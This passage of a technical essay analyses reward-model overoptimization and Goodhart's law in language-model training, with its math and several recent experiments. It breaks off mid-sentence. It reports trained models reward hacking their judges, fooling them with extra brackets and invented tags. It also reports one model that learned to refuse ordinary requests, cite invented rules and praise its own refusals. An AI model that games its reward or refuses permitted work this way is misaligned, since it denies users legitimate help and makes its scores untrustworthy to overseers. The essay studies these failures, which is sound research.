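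In their chess experiments, Maia, a program that imitates human players, correctly predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900. Adding a search that stayed close to Maia's choices raised this to 54.3%, while a search allowed to stray much further from them predicted only 52.4%. Across chess and Go, some search settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation model alone and also predicted human moves better.

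These comparisons start from imitation, so the improvement came from optimizing harder than the reference policy did. They don't show that an anchor to human play helps win at chess, where programs trained without human data are already superhuman. An anchor also isn't the only way to prepare for human partners, since Bakhtin and colleagues mention other research that tries to build agents compatible with people without human data.

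## Why can pursuing an imperfect measure less hard give better results?

Unanchored search weakened the Stratego system because it favoured moves whose value the system overestimated. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate faces a milder version of this problem, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The optimizer's curse*. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high. The chosen option's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased.

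Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2. It shrinks when the options really differ. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give 0.54 for three options whose true values are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart. (A simulation error had produced much smaller figures in the original paper.)

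Disappointment doesn't imply a bad choice, though. With three worthless options, no other way of choosing would have earned more.

### Correcting the estimates

To see whether a softer choice could do better, we need the expected true value of an option given its score. Let the true value V be normal with mean 0 and variance a, and let the score be s = V + X, where the error X is independent, normal and has variance b. Given the score, the probability density of V at v is proportional to

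exp(−v²/2a) × exp(−(s−v)²/2b).

Completing the square in v turns this into a normal curve centred on

E[V | s] = s × a/(a + b).

If errors vary as much as true values do, the best estimate of a true value is halfway between its score and what one would have expected beforehand. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections that shrink estimates in this way.

When every option has the same noise, the correction multiplies every score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. With a = b = 1, scores of 3 and 2 become 1.5 and 1, so a softened method loses half a point on average each time it picks the lower one. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) notes that, with equal normal noise, the top score remains the best choice whatever the distribution of true values. The optimizer's curse alone therefore doesn't justify picking a different option, though it is a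 reason to expect less from the winner.

When some scores are noisier than others, the option with the highest score can have a lower expected value than another option. Suppose a = 1, one option scores 3 with a noise variance of 4, and another scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6. Hard maximization of the raw scores picks the first option and gives an average of 0.6. Entropy regularization at β = 1 picks the first option only 73% of the time, which raises the average to 0.87, and a coin flip raises it to 1.1. But correcting the scores for noise and then taking an ordinary maximum gives 1.6, so even a coin flip, the softest choice, recovers only half of the loss.

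The correction requires knowing something about the noise and how true values vary. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the spread of true values from all the options together. For language models, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. A policy could then maximize the corrected reward without a KL penalty.

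### Four ways a measure can fail

In the equal-noise example, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so the example can't explain overoptimization. The wider problem is usually called Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

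Regressional Goodhart is the effect just described, where selecting for a high score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest type of Goodhart effect to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches options unlike those used to check the measure. Suppose an option at distance x from familiar practice has a true value of x − x²/10, and a developer has seen only options between 0 and 1. If these are evenly spread, the correlation between x and true value is 0.9996, so x looks like an excellent proxy. But true value peaks at 2.5 when x = 5, returns to zero at 10 and falls to −20 at 20. Stopping anywhere between 0 and 10 is better than pushing x to 20, although any noise in the data would make the best stopping point hard to find.

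Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to score long answers highly because informative answers tend to be long. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Manheim and Garrabrant mention windmills, which slow the wind, so building many at a windy site can be less effective than a wind-speed model suggests.

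Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, with some doubt about its historical accuracy, in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned against extrapolating its results to models that could.

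### Rarity as a stand-in for error

KL anchoring doesn't estimate the proxy's error. It penalizes options for being rare under the reference policy, which makes sense if people checked the proxy mostly on that policy's outputs and it is less accurate elsewhere. In the unequal-noise example, a reference that picks the reliable option 90% of the time raises the soft policy's average at β = 1 from 0.87 to 1.37.

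An output's rarity under the reference doesn't always indicate how wrong the proxy is about it. *GARDO* (2025) points out that the anchor can't separate two outputs that are equally likely under the reference, so the anchored policy gives more probability to the one with the higher proxy score, even if it is worse. The proxy may also score some rare outputs accurately. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) warns that keeping the divergence small can miss policies that differ greatly from the initial one but are well covered by the data.

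### How common are extreme errors?

Even independent errors can make true performance fall, if extreme ones are common enough. Suppose half of all options are good and worth 1, the other half are worth 0, and a developer picks at random among options that score at least t. A good option needs an error of at least t − 1 to qualify, and a worthless one needs an error of at least t. The odds that the chosen option is good are therefore

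P(X ≥ t−1) / P(X ≥ t).

The table gives the chance of a good choice when the error is standard normal, exponential with P(X ≥ x) = e^(−x), or power-law with P(X ≥ x) = (1+x)^(−3).

| Lowest accepted score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 63% |
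| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A normal error of 5 is over a hundred times rarer than one of 4, so an option that scores 5 is almost certainly good. Under the power law, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the option's value. Moderate selection therefore works far better than strict selection in that case. A developer who knew the error distribution could do better still by accepting only options that score just above 1, about 94% of which are good. This again means choosing the options with the highest corrected estimates.

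*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options levels off if the measure's errors are exponentially distributed. If the errors follow a power law, the average rises and then falls back to where it was without selection.

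One suggested rule is to select at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where r is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about the top half, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a rough guide at best. For the noise level in the accompanying plots, it sets the limit at about one in 256, but when true values also followed a power law, stronger selection became harmful only at around one in four million.

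*Catastrophic Goodhart*, the 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, gives more general theorems. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value of the accepted options returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options instead grows without limit.

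*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post that preceded the paper, explains the contrast. With normal distributions, a very high total most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one extreme component, which is almost always the error if the error's tail is heavier.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

The paper also proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy earns as much average reward as one likes with as little KL divergence as one likes. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a high level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, at a cost in KL divergence of at most about

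(c/t) × log(1/P(reward > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the reward is the power-law error from the table. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and 0.15 to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the average, but only 0.0003 to the KL divergence. With an exponential reward, the same gain requires a KL divergence of at least 12.2. The same problem appears in the earlier formula for the anchored policy. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the total Z that the formula divides by is infinite at every β, so the objective J has no maximum.

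If the proxy's heavy tail comes from its errors and the true value is light-tailed, these policies get very high proxy reward while their true value stays close to the reference policy's. Training with a KL penalty won't necessarily produce one of these policies. According to the paper, the outcome depends on the training process, and the reward and the divergence might both grow, possibly with better true performance.

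For light-tailed rewards, limiting KL divergence does limit the average reward. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true values have no upper limit, then the anchored policy's true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. These theorems therefore imply that KL anchoring is of little use, because with independent light-tailed errors a developer should eventually weaken the anchor as far as possible, and with heavy-tailed errors the anchor doesn't reliably protect against them. The paper concludes that the KL term alone can't explain why training on learned rewards has worked.

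One reader of the online post objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up back where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that if fine-tuning adds no true value, the model is no better aligned than before. Independent errors can't make the result worse than that in the limit, so the theorems don't cover proxies that lead to active harm.

### The tails of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat were also roughly normal, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

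They also searched for token sequences that Starling rated as highly as possible. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama would almost never have produced it. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so any ordinary KL penalty would discourage it.

This evidence for light-tailed errors is modest because a light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but doesn't prove it, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, strong optimization shouldn't reduce true performance, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that it does. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

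### Errors that depend on the true value

A small example shows how much independence matters. True values are normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The score is then right on average for every option, and no tail is heavy. Yet the average true value of accepted options falls from 0.74 to 0.32 as the threshold rises from 1 to 4. If every option had the same error variance of 4, it would rise from 0.49 to 0.98. Making the scores of the best options exact made strict selection worse, because those options lost the lucky overestimates that would have let them compete with overrated mediocre ones. (*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the limit for extreme thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, since the highest scores come mostly from the top of the noisy band, but true value still fails to grow without limit.)

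Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more generally. If the true value and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, each extra point of score changes the expected true value by

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With c = 0, this rate is the shrinkage factor again. When true values vary more than errors, the rate is always positive, so harder selection keeps helping. When errors vary more, the rate can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. But when true values and errors are jointly normal, the rate is the same at every score, so the expected true value never rises and then falls as the score increases.

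When the error depends on the true value, the rule that lighter tails are safer can also reverse. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, options with low true value tend to have large power-law errors. Strict selection then drives the average true value of the selected options to zero, the lowest possible, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every true value, but thicker tails for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

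They also simulated a system that recommends content, using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape what users ask for. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the true goal correlated at 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

### Penalties that catch rare extremes

KL divergence misses heavy tails because it grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier an option becomes. Chi-squared divergence uses the square:

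χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ ρ(y) (π(y)/ρ(y) − 1)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from ρ to π changes the average error by at most s√χ², where s is the standard deviation of the error under ρ. This holds for any error with finite variance, regardless of how the error depends on the true value. In the power-law example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the move to rewards above 1,000 and about 100 million for the move to rewards above a million, even though KL divergence is lower for the second move.

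*Correlated Proxies* uses this divergence to bound how far true reward can fall behind the proxy. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and their correlation there is r, the gain in true reward is at least

r × (gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − r²) χ²).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove related results for Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL divergence as a limit and log(1 + χ²) as a special case. They show that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the proxy reward bounded for many heavy-tailed rewards. They assume tails no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws. Bounding the proxy reward also doesn't guarantee that true reward rises.

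These stricter penalties, like a quantilizer's cap, limit rare good answers as well as rare errors. If the reference policy solves a task once in a million tries, a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of at least 13.8 from the reference, but a chi-squared divergence of at least 999,999. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* concludes that chi-squared penalties will probably be useful only when the reference policy is already capable.

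## Does KL anchoring protect against a flawed reward in practice?

In theory, the value of anchoring depends on how a proxy's errors are distributed, which nobody knows for a real reward model. Researchers can instead train against a proxy and track true performance. Human judges would make this very expensive, so researchers often replace them with a "gold" model. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy learns from the labels, and a language model trains on the proxy's scores. The gold model's scores then count as the true reward.

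Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this design at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main experiment, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons, then used PPO with no KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on the proxy's scores.

Gold reward first rose and then fell. The researchers fitted the curve

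R(d) = d (A − B log d),

where R is the gain in gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and A and B are constants. The same A worked for proxies of every size, while B was smaller for larger proxies, so their curves peaked later and higher.

The gain is largest where log d = A/B − 1. If m is the KL divergence as a multiple of its value at that peak, the gain as a share of the largest gain is √m (1 − ½ log m), whatever A and B are:

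| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
| half | 95% |
| equal | 100% |
| double | 92% |
| four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |
| ten times | −48% |

If the curve holds, a developer who misses the best divergence by a factor of two would lose at most 8% of the gain. A run that reaches ten times the best divergence would leave the model worse than it was before training.

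Gao, Schulman and Hilton then added KL penalties of different strengths, using one policy and one proxy, both with 1.2 billion parameters. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence but settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The researchers warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

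Retraining the proxy on fresh labels can improve the curve itself. If a developer does this k times, each time using the current policy's answers, the researchers' formula adds B d log k to the gain. The largest gain is then k times as high and occurs at k² times the divergence. This assumes that A and B stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds, and the researchers expect it to fail when k is large.

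### A stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with more recent models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its ratings, some by giving a score directly and others by reasoning first. They then trained three language models against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

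When the judges scored directly, most of the models eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their ratings from the gold judge fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold rating and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the largest direct judge (14B) and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the gold rating declined at every KL weight tested (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), much as it did without a penalty.

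These weights may have been too small to matter. The training method, GRPO, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so even at β = 0.1, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, as a one-point lead did in the three-option example. The rescaling also prevents the penalty from gaining influence as the differences between rewards shrink. A much stronger anchor might have prevented the decline, but it might also have prevented much of the earlier improvement.

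Agreement with the gold judge did not predict which judges would be safe to train against. On held-out answers, the 14B direct judge scored 87.8 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, and a 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the gold ratings of models trained against the 4B reasoning judge kept rising throughout training.

When Liu and colleagues read the Llama model's answers, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite invented rules against them and praise its own refusals. The gold judge rated these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to catch this behavior. The model also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

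The gold judge was therefore a proxy too, and the trained model had learned to exploit its errors. The researchers didn't report using a KL penalty with the reasoning judges, so the result doesn't show whether one would have prevented this. When the final judge is a model, a rising score is weak evidence of improvement unless someone also reads the answers.

### Experiments where the penalty helped

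In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty with two alternatives, reference resets and gradient regularization. They first trained models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models and also judged the results. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

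| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| no regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| reference resets with KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every model size, by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points, and gradient regularization did better. At 1.5B, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, including the initial fine-tuning and the reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. But the KL results ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across those runs, so the starting policy and reward model mattered much more than the choice between the two methods.

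The second set of experiments used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answers and rewarded correct ones. In others, a 1.5B language model, given the right answer, rated correctness from 1 to 5. All runs also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows true accuracy on test problems, with standard deviations over three runs for the 0.5B models.

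| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| no regularization | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

When a model served as the judge, unregularized training reduced the 1.5B model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% instead, which is the clearest case of protection in these studies. For the 0.5B model, accuracy was only 3.5 points higher with the penalty than without it, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the unregularized runs. The researchers saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags.

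A better reward helped more than any of the regularizers. At 1.5B, training with the program and no regularization gave 72.9%, while the best result with the judge was 67.8%. At 0.5B, the corresponding results were 52.1% and 41.0%.

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by about 8 points. The earlier formula for pass/fail tasks implies that a penalty this weak should barely lower the score once training is complete. A correct answer earned a reward of 2 and β was 0.05, so the fully trained model's odds of answering correctly should be e^40 times the initial model's. That would make a correct answer nearly certain even on a problem the initial model solves once in a billion tries. The penalty probably lowered the score by slowing training, which Ackermann and colleagues describe as a common effect. They also didn't tune the KL weight for these problems, so the loss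 may be avoidable.

Even the program's reward measured mathematical accuracy imperfectly, since up to 3 of the 5 available points were for formatting. The unregularized 0.5B model earned slightly more for formatting than the gradient-regularized one but solved fewer problems.

### Flat regions and moving references

Gradient regularization doesn't keep a policy close to its starting point. It subtracts a penalty from the expected reward J:

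J − γ ‖∇J‖².

The gradient ∇J measures how quickly the expected proxy reward changes as the model's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes in the weights affect the proxy reward less.

Flatness matters if similar answers should get similar rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two nearly identical answers differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by more than 3. Reward models usually assume that a person prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The true probability that a person prefers the answer with the higher proxy reward is then at most 62%, but the proxy predicts over 95%, so it is badly wrong about this pair. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy produces many such pairs, so moving it to a flatter region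 removes this kind of error.

To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to adjust the weights to make the gradient smaller. In one set of experiments, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

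The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. A proxy can be both flat and wrong, in which case the penalty could make matters worse. The researchers acknowledge all three limitations, though they didn't find a flat but wrong region in their experiments.

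Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If training fully converges between resets, each round multiplies an answer's weight by exp(r/β). After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

ρ(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

which is the ordinary anchored policy with strength β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore have the same effect as a single run at β = 0.06.

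Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction on TL;DR, a Reddit summarization dataset, with an 8B reward model as the gold standard. With a 1B Pythia model, resets and a fixed penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a clearly higher gold reward. The gold model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. Resets also gained 8 points with a 2.8B Pythia model and 16 with a 0.5B Qwen model, but lost half a point with a 1.5B Qwen model.

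On Pythia 1B, lowering β on a matching schedule without resetting the reference recovered only part of the gain from resets. The researchers attribute the rest to the policy reaching flatter regions. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank, so did the reward model's errors on the policy's own answers. But resets need many more training steps, and on AlpacaFarm they showed no consistent advantage over an ordinary KL penalty.

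### Why the studies disagree

The founding study tested whether a KL penalty raises true reward at a given divergence, while the GSM8K comparison measured how good the model was at the end of training. A penalty can greatly improve the final model without changing the curve of true reward against divergence, by keeping a run from going far past the peak. In the 0.5B runs with a model as judge, accuracy without regularization peaked early and then fell, so a developer could have avoided some of the damage without a penalty by stopping in time.

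Early stopping can't explain the AlpacaFarm gains, because the researchers stopped every run early, including those without regularization. If the penalty only worked like early stopping, it should have added nothing.

Tuning may account for part of the difference. The researchers tried five KL weights at the two smaller sizes and two at 3B, and kept the best, so the optimizer's curse applies. If the settings were equally good, the better of two would exceed their true average by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Selection alone could therefore explain the 8.6-point gain at 3B only if repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 15 points, which seems unlikely. The best of five would exceed the true average by 1.16 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points could explain the smaller gains at the other two sizes.

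The training algorithms also differed. PPO in the founding study and GRPO in Liu and colleagues' work both slow the policy's movement by clipping updates. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. An explicit KL penalty may protect more when nothing else slows the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed that PPO's indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but couldn't explain why. None of these experiments varied clipping and the KL penalty together, so the idea that the penalty helps more without clipping is untested.

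### Anchoring without a reward model

Some popular methods build the KL anchor into the training objective and have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from the formula for the anchored policy and solves for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/ρ(y)] + β log Z.

Two answers to the same prompt have the same log Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The policy then implies how likely a person is to prefer one answer over the other, and training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the human choices.

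Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on TL;DR at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As β fell and the policy moved further from the reference, win rates rose and then declined. At low β, most runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The formula R(d) = d (A − B log d) fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d did about as well.

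The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization of the three methods, with little or none at 6.9B parameters. Its loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

DPO can go wrong because its loss depends only on the relative probability of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and leaves the rejected one unchanged. The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer became half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely. In the second case, the lost probability must go to other answers, which may not appear in the data.

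Rafailov and colleagues also found little relation between win rates and how accurately DPO and SLiC models predicted human preferences. IPO models showed a weak relation, but it disappeared when models of the same size were compared. Training loss predicted win rates no better. So even though the anchor is part of these methods, a developer still needs a separate measure of quality to choose β or a stopping point.

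### Entropy without a reference

An entropy bonus takes less compute than a KL penalty because it needs no reference model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether the bonus could replace the penalty, using the same three sizes of Pythia on TL;DR. They divided the bonus by the length of the answer because a model could otherwise increase it by writing longer summaries.

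At a learning rate where KL-anchored training worked well, every model with an entropy bonus overoptimized quickly, whatever the size of the bonus. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth made training stable for the 1B and 6.9B models. But the 1B model did about as well at that rate without the bonus, so the bonus didn't make it stable. The 2.8B model overoptimized even at a twentieth of the original rate and never beat the model it started from.

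KL anchoring and an entropy bonus behave differently once a policy drifts from its reference. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. With KL anchoring, the penalty for that answer grows by 6.9β, because the answer is now a thousand times more likely than under the reference. An entropy bonus still rewards the model for producing the answer, because it remains very rare. The entropy bonus had the same weakness in the three-option example.

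Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded low entropy. This prevented overoptimization in the 1B model at the higher learning rate, which is some evidence that the original bonus had contributed to the failure. The 2.8B model still failed. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell whether the 2.8B model, the middle size, is harder to train or was unlucky.

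Their results also cast doubt on using a fixed KL divergence as a safety limit. The 2.8B model overoptimized severely at divergences similar to those the 1B and 6.9B models tolerated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that 1.2B and 6B policies performed best at almost the same divergence, but those policies shared a reward model and a training method.

### Other ways to measure distance

KL divergence counts every change in a policy's probabilities, whether or not the change affects quality. According to the founding study, a policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. A different measure of distance might restrain harmful changes more and harmless ones less.

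Chi-squared divergence is one alternative to KL, and it penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed it for direct preference methods in 2025, in a paper whose title includes the phrase "without overoptimization". Çağatan and Akgün say they could not reproduce the results, but they give no details of the attempt, so their report is a reason for caution rather than a refutation.

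*Correlated Proxies* also changes what the penalty compares. It uses chi-squared divergence to compare how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only how they choose actions in the states the new policy visits. The two penalties can rank the same policy changes in opposite orders.

Suppose a driving system makes a thousand decisions per trip, and its reference policy turns onto a dangerous road at the start of 1% of trips. A new policy that always takes that road but otherwise drives like the reference has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, over the whole trip. Another policy that keeps to the usual routes but steers slightly differently, with a divergence of 0.01 at each decision, has a total of 10. The usual KL penalty is therefore more than twice as large for the harmless change in steering as for the dangerous change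 of route.

The chi-squared comparison reverses this order. The first policy spends all its time on a road where the reference spends 1%, which gives a divergence of about 99. The second policy's divergence is only about 0.02 if its steering hardly changes where the car goes. This distinction matters mainly for systems that act over many steps. If a language model's whole answer counts as a single action, both policies face the same prompts, so comparing the states they visit adds nothing.

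## Does choosing less sharply among candidates give better answers?

A developer can also soften optimization without further training by changing how the system selects among a trained model's answers. Best-of-n is convenient for studying this because a single number, n, controls how strongly the selection optimizes the proxy.

### How many candidates?

The reference policy's answers have proxy ranks u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the weight of rank u by n uⁿ⁻¹, so its KL divergence from the reference is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, which gives

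KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The divergence grows slowly, from 1.40 at ten candidates to 5.91 at a thousand. The formula is exact when no two answers tie. In general it is an upper bound (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026, *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*). In the three-option example, where ties were common, best-of-17 had a divergence of 1.51, below the formula's 1.89.

For reinforcement learning, the founding study of overoptimization fitted a curve with a logarithm in it. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a simpler one:

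R(d) = d (α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. (This β is not the regularization strength.) The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain reaches its maximum of α²/(4β).

The constants depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving log n − (n−1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

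| Candidates | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 6.60 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

With these constants, any n from 20 to 2,000 gives a gain within about 8% of the largest, so a developer has a lot of room for error in choosing n. Generating 20 candidates also takes about a seventh as much compute as generating 147.

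The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. It describes averages over many questions, and scores on single questions are much less regular. The researchers' example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top choice among a hundred described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole and had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

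### Finding the best setting

If true reward has a single peak, a developer can find it by raising n until true reward stops improving. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a proof that there is never more than one peak. According to their theorem, as n grows, average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, either rising and then falling, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization, or falling and then rising.

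The proof uses the fact that increasing n steadily shifts weight towards higher proxy ranks. Averaging with these weights smooths out changes of direction in the true reward and can't add new ones. So if the true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases, the average true reward for best-of-n also changes direction at most once as n increases.

However, the theorem claims to cover any bounded true reward that is never negative, and this is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy rank is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and nothing otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

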